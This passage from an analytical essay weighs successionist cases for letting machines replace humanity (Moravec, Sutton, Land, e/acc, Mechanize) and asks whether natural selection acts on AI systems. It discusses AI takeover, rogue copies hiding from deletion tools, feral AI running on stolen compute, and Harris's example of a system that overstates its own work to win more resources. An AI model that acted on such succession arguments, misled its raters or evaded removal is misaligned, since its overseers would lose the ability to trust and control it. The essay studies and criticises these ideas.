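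Human reproductive cloning is a stronger example of societies refusing a technology. Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell, and many countries banned using the method to produce children. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Enforcement has come from national laws, medical regulators and the disapproval of other scientists. More than 25 years after Dolly, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

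But the incentive to clone people has always been weak. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and similar odds in women would mean many miscarriages and probably some severely ill babies. Most infertile couples have other options. A state that cloned its best soldiers would wait about 20 years for recruits who might not want to fight. In the artillery example, *s* would be close to zero.

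Gene editing shows that such restraint can fail when one person is determined enough. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and few scientists defended him.

### Technologies that people held back from

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts published case studies of three technologies that some people held back from despite having good reason to pursue them: human challenge trials, nuclear power and geoengineering. Because the group was looking for restraint, its cases show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds.

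In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether the vaccine works. The incentive to run one was very strong in 2020, when covid was killing thousands of people a day and tens of thousands of people offered to take part. Yet no company used a challenge trial to get its first covid vaccine approved. Regulators and ethics committees could easily prevent this, because a company can't sell a vaccine without approval. They resisted challenge trials through the months that mattered most, although in 2021 British researchers gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated volunteers to study the disease. It is uncertain how much time challenge trials would have saved, because the virus was spreading so fast that ordinary trials also gave quick results, and factories still had to make the doses.

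Nuclear power is a less clear case of refusal. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred of the reactors they had ordered, and placed no new orders between 1978 and the late 2000s. They had only a moderate incentive to build reactors, since they could burn coal and gas instead. Regulators demanded costly changes and protesters went to court, but many utilities also gave up because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. France had similar knowledge and less coal, and its government built enough reactors to supply about 70% of its electricity, against roughly a fifth in the United States. The two rich countries took different paths for decades without either displacing the other, which is good evidence that technology doesn't have to follow a single path.

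Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet is the form of geoengineering that worries people most. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko proposed it in the 1970s, and by 2023 no government had tried it on a large scale. It would cost an estimated few billion dollars a year, which many countries could afford. A hot country might gain a lot, but it would share the cooling with everyone else and take the blame for any drought that followed. Enforcement has been mostly informal. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon test in northern Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, even though the flight would have released no particles.

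Governments have had less success controlling weapons they can build in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted this only in 1992. Many of the programme's scientists had believed that the United States was cheating as well, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

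## Machines as heirs, and the case for letting them take over, 1988 to 2025

Since the late 1980s, a few writers have argued that people should let machines take over, or at least can't stop them. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton describe the machines as humanity's descendants, who will carry on what people have achieved, so human purposes continue after the takeover. The philosopher Nick Land describes capital and machine intelligence as a single process that has used people and will stop needing them, and in his account human purposes end.

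### Moravec's mind children

In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), which Taylor and Dorin quote, one of the last two people alive takes comfort in the thought that "the children of men still live" as machines. Moravec turned this idea into a forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people inherit culture as well as DNA, and by culture he meant the knowledge that people keep in their heads, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on people, but machines do more every year to store it and add to it. Moravec expected machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, so that culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies.

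Moravec wrote of a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he called this a genetic takeover. The term comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals, and that DNA and similar molecules at first helped the crystals and later replaced them. Moravec could welcome a takeover by machines because he valued people mainly for their minds, and he thought too much of what a mind learns is lost when its owner dies.

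Moravec was less clear about how people would live alongside their machine heirs. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he expected machines to spread through the universe and leave the Earth to "meek humans" as a nature preserve. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), he argued that once robots did most of the work, people without jobs could not buy what the robots made, and goods would pile up in warehouses. He proposed taxing the robot companies to pay everyone a pension, and gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Only humans would vote. Engineers would write company law into the software that ran each firm, and law-abiding firms would suppress rogue ones.

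Moravec thought people should have "few qualms" about keeping very superior machines in bondage, because engineers could build them to enjoy it. This protects people better than Butler's hope that machines would be kind, but it treats the machines as servants rather than heirs. Moravec also suggested planetary defence, because activities elsewhere in the solar system might threaten the Earth. People who needed such precautions against their machine heirs might doubt that those heirs were carrying on human purposes.

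Moravec writes in his later book *Robot*, in a passage quoted by Blackwell's, that the machines will "share our goals and values". If they do, they would be heirs in a sense most people care about. But nothing in his economics makes this likely. A robot company on Earth survives by paying taxes and pleasing human customers, while a machine that has left for deep space may not have to do either.

In an interview quoted by Elon University, Moravec said that progress, like evolution, "is inflicted on people", but added that the market would only offer that progress. People would choose to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious. Each purchase would serve the buyer's aim, but no buyer would ever face a choice about the overall result.

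### Sutton's four steps

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he said that machines would surpass people and then succeed them as the main force behind progress. Jack Clark (2023) noted in *Import AI 340* that Sutton did not predict that the machines would harm anyone and, much like Moravec, expected people to be able to arrange a "comfortable retirement". According to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a conference the same year that giving advanced AI systems autonomy might one day be desirable, and even necessary.

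The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), got him to set out his reasoning:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AI systems or augmented humans will inevitably take over. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but they are weaker than they look. Countries held back from human cloning without a world government, though they had little to gain from cloning. The last step often fails within our own species, where clever people work for less clever ones who have money, votes or soldiers. A much larger gap in intelligence may be different, since chimpanzees have no such power over humans. Sutton's conclusion would also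 be true if people improved themselves and nothing replaced them, because it includes augmented humans.

Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship alone is little reason to welcome successors, because the Nazis were human and nobody should want to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have no influence over nuclear weapons or governments, that humanity's record is poor, and that people should not feel entitled to a good future because they were here first. He also wanted any change to be voluntary. But people who would refuse succession have no choice if it is inevitable, and their lack of influence today doesn't justify giving them even less.

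Sutton also described succession as a move from replication to design. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, but he said engineers will understand the machines they design. He expects AI systems to then design other AI systems. Natural selection could still act on these successive designs. Sutton has a business interest in AI. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

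### People as insects and as hosts

In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), the Mexican-American philosopher Manuel DeLanda imagined a robot writing the history of military technology. A human historian would explain how and why people built clocks, engines and computers, but the robot would be looking for its own ancestors. It would hardly care that a human had put the first motor together, DeLanda wrote, because it would see people as "industrious insects" pollinating machines that did not yet have reproductive organs. Taylor and Dorin describe a similar joke in Laurence Manning's story *The Call of the Mech-Men* (1933), where robots from another planet are amused that people think they are the masters of the machines they feed and improve.

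DeLanda changed the narrator of the history but did not recommend that machines replace people. He praised researchers who designed computers as partners for their users, and worried about military efforts to remove people from decisions. Changing the narrator also adds no evidence about whether people served machines or machines served people. A history that follows the machines may leave out people's reasons for building them, but people still had those reasons.

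Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, adopted the robot's view of history. In *Meltdown* (1994) and later essays, he described a loop in which profits pay for machines, machines make cheaper goods, and sales of those goods pay for better machines. He argued that whatever speeds up the loop spreads, while customs and laws that slow it down give way. Intelligence speeds it up, so in his view the loop leads to machine intelligence. Land treated capitalism and AI as the same process, and wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he said that this process grows only in order to grow and that "mankind is its temporary host, not its master".

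This is the strongest form of the reproduction view. Land kept Marx's idea that machinery under capitalism uses the worker, but dropped Marx's hope that people could take over the machinery and use it for themselves.

An economy doesn't strictly need people to buy things. A mine could sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine, and all three could grow without making anything for a household. At present, though, people own the companies, and parliaments and courts decide who may own property. Land is right that capital has broken down many obstacles over several centuries, but one obstacle, laws against child labour in factories, has lasted for more than a hundred years in many rich countries.

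In Land's account, the machines inherit nothing that people value, so he can't offer the consolation that Moravec does. Someone who believed Land's forecast would have no reason to help it come true unless they cared about the growth of the process for its own sake.

### What physics favours

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and gives such a reason. Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a company that designs AI hardware. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-author called Bayeslord argued that physics favours systems that are better at finding and using energy, and that life does this well but intelligent civilisations do it better. They concluded that people should follow "the will of the universe" by speeding up technology, and professed "no particular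 allegiance to the biological substrate".

The movement draws on the work of the American physicist Jeremy England. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2013), England considered something that copies itself at a rate *g* and whose copies fall back into their ingredients at a rate *δ*. The laws that govern molecules also allow each process to run backwards, but this becomes less likely the more heat the process gives off. From this he derived a minimum for the entropy, roughly the disorder, that each act of copying must add to the world:

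entropy produced ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and entropy is in units of Boltzmann's constant. If copying is 1,000 times as fast as falling apart, each act of copying must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy. If it is a million times as fast, the minimum is 13.8.

So fast-growing, durable things have to produce a certain amount of entropy, usually by giving off heat. The formula does not imply that whatever gives off more heat grows faster. Two strains of bacteria can grow equally fast on the same sugar while one wastes more of it and so runs out first. England later argued that under some conditions, matter with a steady supply of energy can settle into arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing it. Matter can also settle into arrangements that absorb energy poorly, as when a singer shatters a glass by matching its natural pitch and the pieces then absorb much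 less of the sound.

Markets don't always favour higher energy use either. An LED lamp gives as much light from about 9 watts as an incandescent bulb did from 60, and LEDs have largely replaced incandescents. Defenders of e/acc can point out that humanity uses far more energy than it did two centuries ago, but people's wish for heat, food and travel explains the increase without a law of the universe.

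Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to act on it. A forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest, but nobody has a duty to start one. Verdon and his allies would say they mean the lasting growth of life and intelligence. In that case they are acting because they value life and intelligence, and they have to defend that value against others, such as the survival of people now alive. A movement to bring about this growth would also be unnecessary if the universe guaranteed it.

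### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, rely on history and economics instead. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. The three founded Mechanize, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported on the company's plan to automate all work. According to Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering*, the company wants to supply the realistic training environments that AI developers lack. The founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

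Much of their evidence consists of cases where people separately invented the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Barnett and colleagues add that the computing power needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained it in 2022.

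Like the pairs Price explained by chance, these pairs do not prove inevitability. The jet engine also shows how much timing can depend on money. Whittle applied for a patent in 1930, but the British Air Ministry would not pay to develop the engine, and he later let the patent lapse for lack of funds. With earlier support, Britain might have had a jet engine years before Germany.

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can restrict a technology, such as nuclear power, that has good substitutes. They think restrictions fail when nothing else offers the same large, quick advantage. Their examples include nuclear weapons, British machine designs, which smugglers took abroad in the nineteenth century, and encryption software, on which American controls collapsed within five years. They give little weight to cloning because any advantage from it would take decades to arrive. Dafoe made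 a similar argument about competition.

They then apply the argument to work. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room being cleaned, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Firms and countries that insisted on keeping people in such jobs would fall behind.

The strongest published reply is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025). Drago is not neutral either, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI systems that each work for one person. He points out that the Mechanize founders narrow their claim. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they become possible, but later say only that technologies with an overwhelming advantage are unstoppable. If we then judge that advantage by whether people adopted the technology, no example could count against the theory.

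Drago also has counterexamples. The founders compare the Aztecs with the Spanish. The two peoples had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids and tax officials. Drago replies that the Aztecs knew of the wheel but never built even a wheelbarrow, though it needs no draught animals.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised it when it could not compete with coal, and now it can. This shows that people can influence which technologies become cheap. It does not refute the Mechanize founders, though, because solar power is a good substitute for coal power, and they accept that people can choose between substitutes. To refute them, Drago would have to show that AI that assists workers is a good substitute for AI that replaces them. He argues that the assisting kind would have more customers and so improve faster, but admits he can't guarantee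 success.

He is less fair when he says that people who thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit. They might recruit because they want to get there first, just as an investor who is sure that someone will build a railway may still want to build it before anyone else does.

The founders argue separately that full automation is desirable because it could bring great wealth and cures that add many years to people's lives. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The founders expect taxes, investments and charity to support people instead. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts technological determinism but presents it as alarming, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well. The founders also concede that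 people can delay a technology, and a 30-year delay, though minor in the history of technology, lasts most of a working life.

### What survives need not be good

Survival shows only that something was good at surviving in the conditions it met. Smallpox survived for many centuries, and people were right to get rid of it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom described how competition could remove everything people value without a war or any other sudden disaster.

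Bostrom imagined minds that run on computers and can be copied. In one scenario, minds do better by handing ever more of their thinking to standard modules, until the economy is busy but nobody in it is conscious. In another, the minds stay conscious, but those that spend time on music, jokes and friendship lose out to those that only work. He considered the objection that such pastimes are useful, since a good joke shows the teller's intelligence. He answered that future minds might prove their abilities more efficiently, for example by letting an inspector certify them.

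The size of the loss depends on whether there is enough land and energy for everyone. If minds that only work and minds with hobbies start with equal wealth, and the first group's wealth grows by 10% a year and the second's by 9%, the first group will be a hundred times richer after about 500 years. The minds with hobbies would still get richer as long as this growth continued, but they would be in danger once land or energy ran short and the others could outbid them. Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton*, a single authority able to settle the most important questions for the whole world, could control such evolution in the long run. It might be a democratic world government, but a bad singleton would have no rival to remove it.

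The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained the trap with an imaginary lake in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In clean water, the lake's thousand fish farms would each earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none makes a profit. They all install filters at $300 a month and earn $700. Then one owner switches his filter off. He earns $999 and the others earn $699. Each of the others can also save $300 by switching off his filter, and his own waste will cost him only $1, but if they all do it, they earn nothing again.

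Alexander argued that when people compete for any one thing, they tend to lose whatever they could give up to get more of it. He thought four things had limited the damage so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination. New technology could weaken the first three, for example by replacing the workers. He discussed Land in the same essay, but wanted to defeat the process rather than side with it. His solution was a superintelligent AI that protects human values, a "Gardener over the entire universe". Like Bostrom's singleton, it would have to be right about what to protect.

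Even someone who cares only about progress has a reason to hesitate to let machines take over. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* argues that humanity is the product of a very long history of improvement, while people still do most of the work of improving AI, so an AI system that destroyed humanity might stagnate. The argument relies on the crude rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will last longer.

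### What an heir has to share

In the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the economist Robin Hanson's view that fear of AI resembles prejudice against outsiders, and that our human descendants will also drift away from our values. Carlsmith agrees that being made of silicon is no reason to care less about someone. He thinks it matters more whether AI systems are conscious and what they value. His stock example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. It could have learned everything it knows from human books, so human knowledge would survive, as Moravec wanted, but the AI would use that knowledge for nothing people care about.

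Carlsmith applies the same test to people. If a small difference in values is enough to make a future under a powerful AI worthless, a future under a powerful human whose values differ slightly from ours might be no better. Either human heirs are less safe than they seem, or an heir can differ from us a good deal and still do well by our standards. He also thinks it matters how heirs get their power. People who disagree about almost everything can share a town if they don't kill or rob one another, and he wants AI systems and people to treat each other much the same way.

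*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that people may protect themselves and their lineage simply because these are theirs, without proving that humans are objectively better. A reply on the same page gives the example of someone who gets to know an AI system and chooses it as a descendant instead of having children. That choice may be reasonable, but the person can't make it for neighbours who want grandchildren.

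Some people in the industry already talk as if everyone had agreed. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports a guest's recollection of a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas catch on because they ease people's grief at becoming obsolete and their dread of catastrophe, and let them feel that they are on the winning side. VanArsdale's chain letters also spread by playing on hopes and fears. An idea that spreads this way may still be true, but its popularity isn't evidence that it is.

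## AI systems as a population bred by humans, 1991 to 2026

Moravec, Sutton and Land forecast what machines would eventually become. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether natural selection already acts on AI systems, and who decides which of them multiply. These questions are easier to investigate.

### From artificial life to competing companies

In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1991), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin described artificial organisms that would at first depend on people to reproduce. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, report that Farmer and Belin expected control over the organisms' evolution to pass from people to the organisms themselves. Farmer and Belin thought this evolution would then be much faster than biological evolution, because the organisms could pass on what they had learned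 and would design new variants instead of waiting for random ones. As with Butler's engines, natural selection would explain less of the organisms' evolution if the designers could better foresee which variants would succeed.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection would act on AI systems and make the most influential of them selfish. He thought AI systems were likely to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Systems vary because armies, companies and private users want different ones. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code and data or imitate a rival's product. Buyers also adopt some systems more than others.

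By "selfish" he meant behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not anything intends it. In his invented example, some firms tell their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) never to break the law, while less responsible firms tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and generally does better, so managers at other firms copy it to keep up, though none of them wants an economy run by lawbreaking agents. But the result depends on how often the police catch offenders, which governments can change.

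Hendrycks's definition of selfish behavior is also very broad. He wrote that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, the power loom was selfish too, even though mill owners bought it to serve their own purposes.

One of Hendrycks's examples of evolution outside biology counts against his conclusion. Some websites required Microsoft's Internet Explorer and users could not remove it, but it still lost to Google's Chrome, which was faster and safer. Browsers met Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, inherited features and spread at different rates, and users ended up with one they preferred. Hendrycks could answer that users choose by what they notice, so a system that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is useful. The outcome would then depend on what users can check, and not on Lewontin's conditions alone.

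### Domesticated or feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI systems are more like domesticated animals than wild ones. Just as farmers breed from the cows that give plenty of milk and don't kick, AI companies, their customers and regulators keep the systems that are helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich expected selfish systems to evolve only if some went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

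In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in the journal *PNAS*. Under *breeder* conditions, people set the criteria and control reproduction. Under *ecosystem* conditions, success depends on whatever helps a system multiply in its surroundings. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a computer world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them.

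Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought the comparison with farm animals was falsely reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which do not affect their control over the animal, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, and people control animals largely because people are more intelligent. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control.

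Chess programs are weak evidence, because they only choose moves on a board and have no information about their owners. A better reply is that breeders often select for controllability. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes by choosing the tamest in each generation, and within ten generations some wagged their tails at people. But a capable AI system, unlike a fox, might work out that it is being tested.

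Müller and his colleagues also pointed out that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Website operators may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replied that breeding does not require a single breeder. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a common plan, and dog owners with different tastes produced very different dogs. He attributes the harm done by a system that criminals have bred to the criminals, just as he attributes the harm done by cigarettes to the companies that designed them to be addictive.

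Domestication is a good answer to the claim that selection is blind, because humans choose which designs multiply. But it doesn't show that those choices are good for anyone else. Tobacco companies, for example, did the selecting, and their choices harmed smokers.

The two sides agree that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and hard to remove. Müller and his colleagues compared trying to control such systems to using antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria behind. Suppose a rogue program has a million copies, and 100 of them can hide from the tool that deletes the others. If the tool removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies, about 1,000 of those survive alongside the 100 that can hide, so the share that can hide rises from one in 10,000 to one in 11. If the population grows back to a million and the tool runs again, about 99% of the survivors will be able to hide.

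Boudry expects something like this to happen one day, by accident or malice, but does not expect it to end the world. Computer viruses and the people who fight them have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, a fungus has wiped out dozens of frog species, and the Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population, though it came nowhere near exterminating it.

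### Who controls reproduction

These arguments rest on a factual disagreement about who controls the reproduction of current AI systems. The clearest case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system described in 2025. It takes a program from its archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on coding problems. The programs are coding agents, so a successful one is also better at producing further versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought such methods were moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry objected that people chose the coding tests, and that an agent has descendants only if it does well on them.

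Each side has described half of a process in which machines now write the variants and people still decide what counts as success. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this arrangement. In the model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power each system gets. That amount is the system's *fitness*, because it determines how many successors the system has.

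In a biological population without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half the population has one offspring each and the other half has three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The next generation is a quarter the first kind and three quarters the second, so its average is 2.5, a rise of one half. Harris shows that nothing guarantees this rise when systems design their successors, since a system with high fitness may design successors with low fitness. Fitness does approach the highest level the systems can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself.

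The system with the highest fitness may not be the one the people in charge wanted. Suppose they rate systems by talking to them. One system does work worth 8 points and describes it honestly. Another does work worth 7 but makes it look 2 points better, so it scores 9 and gets more computing power. Harris concludes that if deception adds to fitness, selection produces systems that are both capable and deceptive. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement. That would remove the benefit of misleading raters, but someone still has to choose a task that measures what people want. Lo and Zhao found that when an evaluation has the wrong target, searching through more variants only makes a population reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

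Human control of computing power is therefore weaker than it sounds, and varies in degree. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, although it may lose customers to a rival. Nobody can recall all the copies of a model with public weights, but each copy runs only while someone pays for the electricity. A program would be feral in Boudry's sense if it ran on stolen computing power and moved whenever an owner noticed it.

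### Language models that train their own offspring

An AI agent with access to its own files can copy its weights to another machine, but an exact copy contains no variation, so copying alone doesn't lead to evolution. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested other ways a language model might reproduce. The main one used models small enough to retrain in every generation. When given the prompt "Let there be life!", each model writes a text that serves as its genome. A computer runs that text as a program, which trains a new model to write the same text. Mutations occur because a language model picks each character partly at random and so sometimes makes a mistake.

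The first genome was 1,791 bytes long, about a page of text, and it trained a model with about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and the others had errors that broke the program. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless error appeared in them and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, so variation was heritable.

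He then started a population of 100 models from a deliberately poor copier, which reproduced itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Each model had the same amount of computation and used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. He drew the next generation's 100 models at random from all the offspring. After 16 generations, the models copied themselves exactly 92% of the time. The improvement came from two accidental deletions that enlarged the model and made it learn faster.

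In an earlier run, the computer chose parents by how quickly they trained. One mutant had lost its genes, so it barely trained and finished very quickly. The computer gave it 99 of the 100 parental places in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out.

In a separate line of models, Hintze chose the offspring that were best at a simple task, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, and the line reached a perfect score in 107 steps. In another line, the genome also contained 100 facts that had no effect on reproduction. After 300 steps, 26 of them had changed, including one that now read "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" So selection preserved or improved what affected reproduction, while the rest drifted.

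These models depended on a surrounding system that supplied the computers and power, ran the genomes, prompted each model for its offspring and enforced the budget. A commercial language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genome. Hintze replies that a virus also needs a host's machinery, and that no organism makes everything it needs. This fairly answers anyone who denies that the models replicate, but people were still in control, because they set the rules and could stop the experiment at any time. To be temes in Blackmore's sense, the models would have to keep multiplying when nobody wanted them.

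Larger models were much harder to reproduce in this way. Hintze used text generated by a model with 0.6 billion weights to train a new one. After two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about two days on a powerful rented processor, the new model beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as the original did. Producing 100 better copies would have taken about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

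In another experiment, models copied their weights directly and added random changes. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out, but in 12 populations at that rate, nearly all the surviving models had acquired the same small error. It turned the mutation step in their code into a comment, so it no longer ran, and the models copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

### Personas that users pass on

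Some chatbot characters may already spread with human help. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez collected posts, mostly from Reddit, by people who believed they had awakened a persona in a chatbot. Many had been using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some posted texts, often called "seeds", meant to make the same persona appear in another conversation or model.

Text written by a chatbot persona spreads much like a chain letter. The persona's user shares it, and other people paste it into their own chatbots. As with chain letters, a wording could spread whether or not it helped its users.

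But the collection can't show how often this happens. Lopez could find only people who posted in public, and those who tried a seed once and lost interest had little reason to post. Without knowing how many people used each text and what happened next, nobody can tell which wordings spread better or whether most seeds have any descendants.

Personas in different conversations may also be alike because everyone using GPT-4o was talking to the same model, so a vague mystical prompt could produce much the same character each time. To show that a persona inherits its features from a seed, someone would have to make an unusual change to the seed and find that change in later personas, but not in those that appeared without the seed. If the features come from the model, they last only as long as OpenAI keeps the model running.

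### Humans and AI as one unit

Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI might become parts of one new evolutionary unit, and Rainey returned to the idea in 2026. Biologists call it a *major transition* when formerly separate reproducers become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. The bacteria that became mitochondria, for example, now divide inside our cells, and a child inherits them from its mother.

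Two populations can depend on each other, as farmers and wheat do, and still reproduce separately. A farmer's child is not born with a particular wheat plant. Similarly, most people who use AI have children while companies copy the models, and nothing ties one family's descendants to one line of models.

To see what a transition would require, suppose every child received a copy of its parents' AI assistant, with everything it had learned about the family, and families with some kinds of assistant raised more children than others. Selection could then act on the family and its assistant together. If families and their assistants stayed together for many generations, people might lose the ability to raise children without an assistant, and the assistants might have no way to multiply except by being passed to children.

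The example also shows why a transition might not be good for people. Most cells in a human body stop dividing when further growth would harm the body, and failure to stop is called cancer. Parts of a larger unit can do well, but selection favours whatever helps the unit reproduce, and the parts' purposes matter only to the extent that they affect its reproduction. However, a transition would take many human generations, and people replace their software every few years.

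### Butler's conjecture as a model

In 1863 Butler guessed that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao turned this idea into a mathematical model in their preprint *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They describe the model's thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

The model describes competing *lineages* of AI models or running copies, in which later members inherit weights, code, data or training methods from earlier ones. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a copy either helps people or uses all its resources to multiply. Lineages differ in the share of their copies that help people, and each generation inherits that share from the last.

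Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in shared software or a loss of power, hits every copy in a lineage at once. Copies then leave successors only if people restore them or the lineage can repair itself. The symbols are:

- *f* is the share of copies that help people.
- *p* is the probability of a shock in any generation.
- *c* is the cost of helping, as a fraction of a copy's resources.
- *m* is the number of successors a copy has in a normal generation if it does not help.
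- *s* is targeting accuracy. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*.
- *r* is 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if people choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
- *H* is human repair capacity, the number of successors a copy has because people restored it.
- *A* is the number it has because the lineage repaired itself.

If people give no rewards in normal times, the average number of successors per copy is:

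| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| **Helpful copy** | *sH* + *A* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| **Unhelpful copy** | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* | *m* |

Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so in the long run the most common lineage is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, a lineage's size changes by a factor of *fH* in a shock and *m*(1 − *cf*) otherwise. Leaving out the parts that do not depend on *f*, we need the largest value of

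*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*)

The best share of copies that help, *f*, is the one at which a small increase gains as much in shocks as it loses in normal times. This happens when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. If the probability of a shock, *p*, is 0.02 and the loss from helping, *c*, is 0.10, the best share is 20%.

Three hypothetical lineages each go through 50 generations, one of which includes a shock. If no copies help, people restore none of them after the shock and the lineage ends. If all of them help, people restore every copy, but the lineage loses 10% of its growth in each of the other 49 generations. If 20% help, people restore only a fifth of the copies, but the lineage loses just 2% of its growth in each normal generation and ends up about 13 times as large as the fully helpful one. Helping protects a lineage against shocks, but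 a lineage that helps too much grows more slowly and falls behind.

### Hedge, leakage and substitution

With imperfect targeting and some self-repair, Lo and Zhao obtain

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/*r*

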